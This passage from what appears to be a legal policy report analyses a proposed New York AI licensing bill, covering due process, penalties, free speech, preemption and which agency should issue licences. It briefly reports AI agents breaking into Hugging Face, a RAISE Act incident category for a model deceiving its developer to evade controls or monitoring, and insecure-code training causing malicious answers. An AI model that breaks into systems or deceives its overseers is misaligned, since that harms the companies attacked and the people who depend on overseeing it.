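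A regulator that suspends a licence without a hearing must hold one soon afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that New York's racing regulators could suspend a harness-racing trainer without a prior hearing after a drug test on his horse, but that they had violated his rights because the law did not assure him a prompt hearing afterwards. On that reasoning, the secretary could suspend Larkfield at once over the missed tumours but should hold a hearing within days. Larkfield should get a hearing before any suspension for a late report, because a late report endangers nobody.

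Mark and Scher also point out that a licence with no end date gives its holder an indefinite claim. If the licence lapsed unless the company renewed it, the state would have less to prove when removing a bad operator. This is another reason for the bill to set a fixed term.

At a hearing, Larkfield can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the state's. If it loses, it has thirty days to appeal in writing, but the appeal goes to the same department. The Supreme Court has allowed similar arrangements. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), it let a Wisconsin medical board decide whether to suspend the licence of a doctor the board had investigated.

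The more serious problem is that the department has no deadline for deciding the appeal. New York's general rules give a company four months to challenge an agency's final decision in court, but the company usually has to finish the agency's own appeal first. A slow department could therefore keep Larkfield from both operating and going to court. A thirty-day limit, with an independent hearing officer, would largely solve this.

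Two other sections favour the state more heavily. When a hearing finds that an unregistered system is high-risk, section 510 makes the finding final but lets the secretary, though not the company, reopen it if new information appears. Under section 530, a developer accused of running a banned system must shut it down before petitioning for a hearing, though either side can then appeal as of right.

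### Fines and prison

For most violations, including operating without a licence, the bill provides only a civil penalty. The department or the attorney general must sue for it. The penalty can't exceed what the company gained from the violation or the actual damage it caused, whichever is greater.

Suppose Larkfield releases an upgrade without approval and earns $300,000 from it, nobody gets hurt, and officials detect one such violation in four. If Larkfield has to hand over the $300,000 only when it is caught, it still gains $225,000 on average. A cap of several times the gain would remove the temptation. Without one, the secretary may have to threaten a company's licence over fairly small offences, because the fine is too low to deter them.

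The criminal penalties mainly target people who let source code leak. Section 518 applies once so many people have copied the critical parts of a high-risk system's source code that nobody can practically control its use. An employee who wilfully causes this commits a class E felony, which carries up to four years in prison in New York, while negligently causing it is a misdemeanour. People who did not know of the risk are exempt.

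A harsher rule covers banned systems and those described in "paragraph (f)" of the high-risk list. Releasing one of these, even negligently, is a class C felony with a maximum sentence of fifteen years. Paragraph (f) covers financial software, but the sponsors probably meant paragraph (i), on autonomous weapons. As the bill stands, an engineer who carelessly leaked a credit-scoring program could face a much longer sentence than one who deliberately published the code that runs a city's water supply.

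### When a licence restrains speech

The First Amendment protects speech against the states as well as the federal government. A licence that covers speech is a prior restraint, and courts have allowed such licences only with safeguards.

The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Under Maryland's law, a cinema that disagreed with the board had to start a court case itself and prove that the film deserved protection, with no assurance of a quick decision. From *Freedman* and later cases, Mark and Scher draw four safeguards:

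- clear standards for granting or refusing the licence;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Not every licence needs all four *Freedman* safeguards. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned sexually oriented businesses, the leading opinion dropped the requirement that the city go to court to defend each refusal, because the city was deciding who could run a business rather than judging films one at a time. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court approved permits for large events in parks without the full *Freedman* procedure, because the rules did not depend on what people would say at the events. Mark and Scher conclude that content-neutral schemes need no procedural safeguards. That goes a little too far, since the Court in *Thomas* still expected adequate standards and effective court review.

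These cases suggest that courts would treat a licence for an AI company more leniently than approval of each model, because approving a model can resemble approving a film. The New York bill requires both, and it is weak on most of the safeguards. Its test of whether an applicant's character will "command the confidence of the community" is no clearer than "the public interest", a standard the Supreme Court called illusory in a case about permits for newspaper racks. The bill sets deadlines for changes to a licensed system (section 519) but none for a first application. A secretary who disliked a chatbot could therefore delay a decision indefinitely, and running the chatbot in the meantime would be illegal. The bill doesn't provide for court review either, so applicants would have to rely on the state's general law.

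The bill handles the burden of proof better than it first appears to, because the secretary must find an applicant unfit before refusing it a licence. The rule proposed earlier, that Larkfield should have to show its program is safe, would be riskier for a chatbot. A workable compromise would require the developer to hand over its test results and the agency to state in writing which result fell short of which published standard. If the developer sued, the agency would have to defend that finding.

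### *Bernstein* and the licensing of code

The best-known attempt to apply these rules to software began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the US State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence for the source code, a set of instructions in English, and his academic paper on the method. After he sued, the department said the paper was not restricted.

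In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who had already ruled that source code is speech, held that the State Department's licensing rules for encryption exports were an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton moved the licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department that year, and in 1997 the judge struck down Commerce's rules as well.

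In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with Bernstein. They reasoned that source code is expressive because programmers write it for people to read, even though a computer runs a translated version. They also found serious faults in the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, which the judges considered hardly a limit. Officials had ninety days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court. Because the rules threatened expression and gave officials so much discretion, Bernstein could challenge them without first applying for a licence.

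According to Internet Library, the third judge thought that source code is mostly a tool for operating computers. One of the two judges in the majority saw merit in that view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion less than five months after issuing it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeal court sent the case back in April 2000 without deciding it. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) recounts that the dispute ended a few years later on a technicality. That article was prompted by federal control of AI releases in June 2026, over which one company has sued. Mark and Scher are mistaken in writing that the government withdrew the case, but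 they are right that *Bernstein* is not binding, so a court in New York could adopt its reasoning or ignore it. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents their paper as a starting point for further work.

The reasoning would be a problem for the New York bill, which regulates source code heavily. Section 518 sets no standard or deadline for granting a developer written authority to release high-risk code. Section 522 lets the secretary forbid anyone to see a licensee's code, subject only to a written justification. A researcher who wanted to publish an algorithm for predicting patients' behaviour would be in much the same position as Bernstein.

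The bill therefore places its strictest controls on source code, which probably has the strongest constitutional protection. Replacing "source code" with "weights" in these sections would direct the controls at what makes a trained model dangerous. It would also make them easier to defend in court, because the argument that weights are speech is weaker.

### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein (2024) concludes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which asks whether someone meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience would probably understand it. A file of weights fails both parts of the test because nobody writes or reads it as code. Mark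 and Scher agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write these in readable text and discuss them with one another.

Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models are "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they make them from. On this view, a law that restricts them must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The argument has some force, because a language model does little except produce language, and its functional parts are hard to separate from its expressive ones. But it is weaker than it seems, because a model made from millions of people's sentences is not necessarily a message from any of them.

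In February 2026 a federal appeals court made it harder to claim First Amendment protection for code merely because it is code. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with 3D printers. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment covers some code but not purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. It dismissed the case because the company hadn't explained what its files expressed.

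Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ghost gun ruling nevertheless improved technology companies' chances, because it confirmed that sufficiently expressive code can qualify as protected speech. A developer of open-weight models could try to meet that test by showing that researchers study and modify its weights to exchange ideas.

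The court refused a rehearing in April, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered automatically or only if it shows further signs of expressiveness. They argue that the appeals courts now disagree.

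New York is in a different circuit, the Second, which has a more useful precedent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that code can be both functional and expressive, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule against publishing weights that help people build biological weapons would probably get the same treatment there.

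### Are outputs speech?

A model's output has a better claim to protection, because people read it. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that this output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what AI may tell people. Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS* goes further and argues that almost all regulation of AI would then be illegal. A reader replied that most proposed rules concern conduct, such as safety testing and data handling, and that AI agents resemble human agents more than speech. The reply is convincing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so by producing text, but the break-in was still conduct rather than an expression of opinion.

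The main argument against protecting AI outputs is that they have no speaker. Lawfare points out that a chatbot can describe the mating habits of an insect its developers have never heard of, or name a favourite Beatle whom neither they nor the user would choose. Peter Salib, in the *Washington University Law Review*, reaches the same conclusion but accepts that some protection remains, because the Constitution also limits how far governments can regulate the tools people use to speak and listen. A city that banned loudspeakers, for example, would be restricting its citizens' speech even though loudspeakers have no opinions.

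Mark and Scher give more weight to the people who use a chatbot and the people who read its output. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a leaflet is still speaking, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. Their view seems better for ordinary chatbot use, but it gives little help to a company whose AI agents act without anyone reading what they write.

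Safety tests raise a harder problem because a court might apply strict scrutiny to them. If a developer fails because its model explains how to make a biological weapon, the state has judged the model by the content of its answers. Training a model to pass could also change how it answers harmless questions. Mark and Scher note that training a model to write insecure code has made it give malicious answers in unrelated conversations, so nobody can be sure that safety training will affect only the intended answers.

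Mark and Scher think a narrow rule about such weapons could survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed the government to forbid training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack. In 2025, Mark and Scher were less confident about a rule based on the risk that developers lose control of their models, which some judges might find too speculative. The Hugging Face break-in gives a state better evidence of that risk than it had then.

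Some of the New York bill's wording would be much harder to defend. Section 521 allows special requirements for systems whose misuse risks "undermining or impacting the democratic process" or causing "significant harm to the social fabric". A chatbot that helps voters argue against the governor, who appoints the Secretary of State, has an impact on the democratic process. Under the bill's binding code of conduct, developers' systems also shouldn't "unduly influence" people. Officials could use rules like these to punish a company for its model's opinions. Even Lawfare's defence of safety laws accepts that courts should strike down a ban on AI that criticises the government.

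In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. This is sensible advice for New York, because clear standards, deadlines and court review would place little burden on the state. They would also protect Larkfield, whose scan reader a court would probably treat as a medical tool, however it ruled on chatbots.

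### Business in other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this a limit on state law. A state generally can't favour its own businesses over those of other states, or put a burden on interstate trade that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefit.

The New York bill passes the first part of this test. If anything, it is harder on local companies, since a Buffalo developer must register even if all its customers are in Ohio. On the second part, the state would rely on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, though almost all the pork Californians ate came from elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and refused to invalidate a state law merely because it changes how companies in other states do business. New York can therefore probably require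 a licence for any high-risk system used in New York, even if its developer is in California.

Section 519 goes further. It bans unapproved modifications and upgrades to every version in public or private use, with no mention of New York, so a Californian developer with one customer in Buffalo would apparently need the secretary's consent to upgrade the service for people in Ohio. *Ross* leaves more room to challenge a law that directly controls transactions entirely outside the state. Section 506 has a similar problem, at least where the other state has no objection, because it requires rules to stop unlicensed AI from moving "from this state to other states".

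New Jersey's law on gun files is drafted more carefully, because it applies only to recipients in New Jersey. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and doesn't send the files to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The company sued under the Commerce Clause, but the trial court dismissed that claim along with the others, and the Third Circuit didn't consider it because the company left it out of the appeal.

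Limiting section 519 to versions available in New York would remove most of the risk. Some developers would still delay an upgrade everywhere because running two versions is expensive, but that would be their own commercial decision.

### Federal preemption

Congress can displace state law by saying so in a statute. Federal law also overrides state law where a company can't obey both, where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or where Congress has taken over regulation of a whole field.

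Federal law may already limit what New York can require of Larkfield. It bars states from setting safety requirements for a medical device that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court has applied this rule strictly to devices with full premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and less strictly to devices the agency cleared because they resembled an earlier product. Software that reads scans usually takes the second route. If Larkfield's program had full approval, New York probably couldn't order the company to change how the program finds tumours.

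#### Attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered a general ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban was originally to last ten years, but its supporters later cut it to five and applied it only to states seeking federal broadband grants, according to Tech Policy Press. The Senate removed it from the budget bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again with the annual defence bill, but *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (Axios, 2025) reported in early December that the final text didn't include preemption.

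President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these steps and the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that neither the President nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

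EPIC is right about the executive order, because a president can't repeal a state statute. An agency can sometimes preempt state law through a binding regulation, but only if Congress has authorized it, and a policy statement is weaker than a regulation. Lawsuits and lost grants can still pressure a state. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder one. No court had ruled by then, so the case set no precedent, but other governors could see the result.

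#### The next Congress

A federal statute is now more likely than another executive order to determine whether a state licence survives. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that the draft would preempt only state laws on AI development.

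The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Those areas include several of the conditions New York would attach to a licence, though not the duty to hold one. The bill would preserve general laws, as well as rules for businesses that use AI, so New York could still regulate hospitals that use AI.

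On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes this to "floor preemption", under which the federal act would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, but Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a House majority of at least 259 to 173. The new version would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

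Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued on 1 December for one national standard, saying that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, responded to the idea of a temporary ban on state rules by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

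Their positions are closer than they sound. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, as would the governors of both parties whose recommendations appear in PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. States would keep control over the use of AI in fields they already regulate. Under that division, New York could license Larkfield, but the federal government would supervise the companies that train the largest models.

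Floor preemption would leave New York more room than that, but it would create a new argument about what counts as "more protective". The state would point out that a licence, unlike a published report, can stop a dangerous release. A developer could answer that a long wait for approval protects nobody. New York would have a better case if each condition of the licence corresponded to a federal duty and clearly exceeded it, for example by requiring incident reports sooner. Its bill also has a severability clause, section 531, so if a court held the rules for frontier developers invalid, Larkfield would still need a licence.

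## Which agency of a US state should issue the licence

If New York can lawfully license Larkfield, a state agency must review the application. The New York licensing bill gives that job to the Department of State. The legislature has since created an office to regulate the largest AI developers, but placed it in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers.

### What the agency needs

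The agency needs people who can test a model, or at least recognise when someone else has tested it badly. Without them, officials would have to take Larkfield's figures on trust. Like other licensing agencies, it also needs forms, a public register, staff who chase missing documents, and hearing officers who can decide within days whether a suspension should stand. A court may overturn a sound decision if the agency reached it unfairly.

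The agency's inspectors must be able to demand logs and visit data centres, and its penalties must exceed what a company earned from the violation. The agency should also have a steady income, because AI companies would hire away its best testers if the state cut its budget for even one year.

Officials shouldn't own shares in the companies they license or expect to work for them soon. Nor should they be responsible for helping the industry grow, because every licence they refused would then count against their success. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this conflict for twenty years because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

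In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear reactors and to license those reactors for safety. During the 1960s critics complained that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the commission had not properly considered the environmental effects of new plants. In 1972 the commission opened hearings on emergency cooling systems for reactor cores, and some of its own experts doubted that its standards were adequate.

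Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, while a separate agency took over research and development. But the new regulator inherited many of its predecessor's staff and rules. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator. A state that told its AI regulator to attract AI companies might therefore have trouble undoing the effects later, even if it repealed that duty.

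### New York's Department of State

The Department of State licenses or registers people in more than thirty occupations, including real-estate brokers, home inspectors, barbers, cosmetologists, private investigators and security guards. It also keeps the state's records of corporations, so it probably already has Larkfield's name and address.

The department's investigators look into complaints and inspect businesses such as barber shops. Its administrative law judges hear disputes about licences it has refused or wants to suspend. Larkfield would therefore be dealing with an office that already sends notices, holds hearings and writes decisions.

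Most of this work involves applying settled standards. A barber or broker completes the required training or passes an examination, and officials check the proof. Nobody has written an equivalent examination for an AI that reads scans, let alone for a general chatbot. The department can employ specialists, since it already has some technical staff to administer the state's building code. But building officials can rely on decades of experience with fires and structural failures, and none of the department's usual work involves testing a neural network.

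The licensing bill would make it slow to hire engineers. Section 502 of the New York State Assembly's text puts most new investigators and assistants in the competitive class of the civil service, where the state normally hires by examination. This protects the jobs from political patronage, but an AI company could hire the same engineer within weeks. The licensing rules would take effect a year after the bill became law, which leaves little time to recruit a new team.

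The department could use outside experts instead. The bill allows it to sign contracts and agreements, so it could ask the state's Department of Health to judge Larkfield's test results, or hire assessors for a frontier model. It would still need a few experts of its own to choose the assessors and notice a bad report.

The best argument for the department is that it is used to licensing trades with little in common, and the bill covers medicine, transport, advertising, finance and policing. It also has no duty to promote AI. But it would start without the most important skill, which is judging AI programs, so it would probably struggle to judge Larkfield's even if it processed the application competently.

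#### The advisory council

The bill's sponsors seem to have expected this problem, because section 504 creates an advisory council to supply expertise. The Secretary of State chairs it. The other members are four people from the AI industry and eleven officials:

- the heads of the agencies for the environment, financial services, health, labour, transport, human rights, the state police, homeland security and information technology;
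- the attorney general;
- the state comptroller, who audits the government's finances.

The council gives non-binding advice on applications, comments on every rule the department makes, and can recommend what a company should change before it releases a new version. Members are reimbursed for expenses but are not paid.

The health commissioner's staff could tell the secretary a lot about how hospitals would use Larkfield's program. But for a frontier model, the only council members the bill requires to know anything about AI come from the companies that need licences. The bill reserves no seat for an independent researcher, a doctor or a consumer group. The governor appoints twelve of the sixteen members, counting the secretary, so the council offers little protection against a governor who wants to favour a company.

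Conflicts of interest are a further weakness. Section 506 requires rules to keep people with "control over the approval" of a licence from having an interest in it. An industry member could argue that giving non-binding advice isn't control, and then advise the secretary to refuse a competitor's licence. The bill should bar members from considering applications by their own companies or direct competitors, and give two of the four industry seats to independent evaluators.

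### "The director" and "the office"

The bill gives roles to a "director" and an "office" but defines neither. The director assesses systems (section 501) and advises the department on its rules (section 506), and an applicant commits a crime by withholding facts that the director needs (section 508). The office sets cybersecurity standards for outside software that connects to a licensed system (section 523) and can order a company to stop an activity immediately when waiting fifteen days for a hearing would endanger the public (section 509).

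The bill would become part of the State Technology Law, which already defines "office" and "director". The New York State Senate's *State Technology (STT) CHAPTER 57-A, ARTICLE 1* defines the office as the Office of Information Technology Services and the director as its head. The director is also the state's chief technology officer, according to the New York State Senate's *Office of information technology services; director, organization and employees*. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 202* defines "office" the same way for another part of the law.

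These definitions don't settle the matter, because those in Article 1 apply only to that article and the bill would create a new Article 5. But the two articles also have a similar layout. The New York State Senate's *Office of Information Technology Services* lists its contents as definitions, the agency's powers, an "advisory council for technology" and the council's powers. The bill follows nearly the same order, with an advisory council for artificial intelligence.

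An early draft may have given the licence to the technology office, and the sponsors may have later moved it to the Department of State but missed some of the references. Some of the wording could also have come from the Cannabis Law, since New York has an Office of Cannabis Management with an executive director. Section 502 of the bill provides for appeals by a "registered organization", a term from the state's medical cannabis rules that has no use in the bill. The text fits either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

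The mistake would matter most in an emergency. If the Department of State ordered Larkfield to shut down its program under section 509, Larkfield's lawyers could argue that the power belonged to the technology office and that the order was invalid. The department could probably rely on its other emergency powers, but a court might spend days on the question while hospitals waited. The sponsors should replace "office" with "department" in section 509 and name the technology office wherever they want its advice.

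### The RAISE Act's office and duties

New York has already assigned its main AI safety law, the RAISE Act, to a different agency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced that she and the legislature had agreed on changes. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the Act much closer to California's SB 53 and take effect on 1 January 2027.

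The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office within DFS that reports to the superintendent of financial services. All frontier developers have two main duties:

- They must publish a short report on each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release. It covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.
- They must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

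Developers that also meet the Act's revenue test, which it calls large frontier developers, have further duties:

- They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework has to cover testing, the security of weights, outside evaluation and the company's internal use of its models.
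- They must summarise their risk assessments for each new model in the report they publish with it.
- They must send the office a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- They must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of its costs.

The incident rule has much the same gap as California's, because three of the four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The rule excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in might have qualified, but OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether several of the rule's terms applied.

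The public won't see the incident reports or the quarterly summaries. From January 2028 the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents. The office can pass individual reports to other government bodies, including the attorney general.

#### The disclosure statement

The Act's section on disclosure statements reads more like a licensing law than its other sections do. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. In that respect the Act is stricter than the licensing bill, which requires a licence before development only for autonomous weapons.

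The statement requires only a company's names and addresses, three contacts, and some information about its owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A company listed on a stock exchange must name only those who own at least half, so most large listed companies would have no owners to name.

The company must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. The licensing bill's sponsors could usefully copy both rules.

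DFS divides the full cost of running the system among the large developers in "pro rata" shares. The Act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else. If ten companies split a budget of $10 million equally, each would pay $1 million. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and a negligible share for the largest.

#### Penalties

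The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and a company's failure to follow its own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the Act's penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers. Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

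After notice and a hearing, the office itself can fine a company $1,000 for each day it lacks a valid disclosure statement. A company that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of $500 million in revenue. The attorney general might also ask a court to stop the company, because New York's general business-fraud law allows injunctions against repeated illegality. The threat of an injunction would probably worry the company more than the fine.

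#### How close this comes to a licence

Filing the disclosure statement is registration, as this report uses the term. The office can't refuse a statement because a company's managers are dishonest or its model is dangerous. A company satisfies the ownership rule by listing its owners, even if one has been convicted of fraud. The office also can't suspend the statement after an accident. The Act doesn't require officials to test a model or approve its release, or expressly empower them to inspect the company.

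The office can make rules, and may consider requiring more reports and publications. A court would probably not let it use that power to create a licence, since it is up to the legislature to decide whether companies need permission to operate.

Even so, the Act supplies much of what a licensing system needs, including a form, a public list, a renewal date and funding. The legislature would have to add standards for refusal, a deadline for decisions, powers to inspect and suspend, and a right of appeal. It would also need a separate test to cover Larkfield, which does not train models near frontier size.

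AEI prefers to begin with compulsory disclosure, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason to keep detailed engineering standards out of a statute, but a weaker objection to a licence based on a company's own safety case. The company could revise its methods as the technology changed, and officials could still stop a release if the evidence was poor.

#### The office since March

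The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Its first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, whom Hochul introduced on 21 September. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes him as a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. He seems well suited to writing rules and checking filings, but the office will need other people to tell whether a company has tested its model properly.

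Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* reports that the state budget provides $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, and that the state hadn't announced how many people it would hire. At $200,000 each, the whole sum would pay for 52 people for a year, with nothing left for computers. That many people might be plenty for reading reports from a handful of companies, but it is half the staff estimated earlier for examining 200 licensed systems.

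DIGIT will get some technical help from a new centre at Binghamton University, a state university. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. It has $55 million in donations and capital, about five times the amount for implementing the Act. If the centre builds a good team, DIGIT could ask it to repeat a licence applicant's tests, though the law would have to give the centre access to unreleased models.

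National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that DFS has opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January, and that DFS guidance gives them thirty days after each quarter to file summaries of internal risks. The Paypers reports that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson would not explain how.

DIGIT's mission has a mild version of the Atomic Energy Commission's problem. *Governor Hochul Unveils Proposals to Protect Consumers and Workers*, a January press release from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, said DIGIT would keep New Yorkers safe online while "protecting New York's position" as a state that invests in innovation. No law obliges DIGIT to bring AI companies to New York, and a sentence in a press release is far weaker than the 1954 statute. But if DIGIT gained the power to refuse licences, the governor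 should leave investment to the state's economic development agency.

#### A proposal to strengthen the Act

At the end of October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0. The bill would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they had no products on sale. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that these companies would have to report quarterly on how much of their AI research was automated, and to report any significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours.

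The bill would also require independent "frontier examiners", licensed by the state, to evaluate the companies. Licensing examiners would be easier for New York than licensing the companies, because officials would judge an examiner's training and independence much as they judge an accountant's. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers, or the companies could "run circles around them".

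The proposal would let DIGIT limit the computing resources a company uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous work or restrict a model's deployment in New York. These powers would give the state some of the control that a licence would, but companies could still start without permission, and officials would have to intervene afterwards. Like the licensing bill, the proposal will need a sponsor to reintroduce it in 2027.

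### What other states chose

California's SB 53 divides the work among three state offices. The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes, receives reports of critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent, according to JD Supra. The attorney general sues violators, and the state's technology department recommends changes to the law's definitions.

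An emergency office makes sense for receiving urgent reports, because it has people on duty at night and knows how to reach hospitals and power companies. It would be an odd choice to issue licences, because its staff are used to responding to disasters, and licensing mostly involves reading evidence about disasters that might happen.

The final version of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have created a more specialised body, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the state's Government Operations Agency. Its members would have included experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, as well as people from the AI industry and the open-source community. The board would have approved regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should examine them, but it would not have licensed anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The board's membership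 is still a better model for New York than a council of busy agency heads, because the bill required several members to have specific expertise.

Hawaii's SB 2572 of 2024 came closer to product approval. The bill, which did not become law, would have created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation within the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs and banned deploying an AI product until someone submitted proof that it was safe. Like New York's Department of State, the department licenses many occupations, but it also supervises banks and insurers, so Hawaii would have had both kinds of experience in one agency.

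North Carolina's Senate Bill 624 of 2025 proposed a licence for chatbots that deal substantially with health information. The bill appears to make the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, responsible for issuing it. The department's lawyers would be good at spotting a chatbot that made false medical claims, but they would need outside doctors to judge whether its advice was sound. Because the licence would cover only health chatbots, the department would at least know what kind of expert to hire.

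### Rating the candidates for New York

The ratings below are judgements about each agency as it stands in December 2026, assuming the legislature would give it the power to issue licences.

| Agency | Technical staff | Licensing and hearings | Inspection and punishment | Steady funding | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of State | Weak: no experience of testing AI models | Strong: licenses many occupations and has its own hearing judges | Fair: has investigators, but the bill's fines are low | Fair: fees must cover costs, but the legislature limits hiring | Good: no duty to promote AI, though the secretary answers to the governor |
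| DFS | Fair: cybersecurity experience and help from Binghamton, but a very new AI team | Strong: licenses and examines financial companies | Good: experienced examiners, though the RAISE Act gives few powers over AI companies | Strong: charges developers for its costs | Fair: DIGIT's mission includes protecting innovation |
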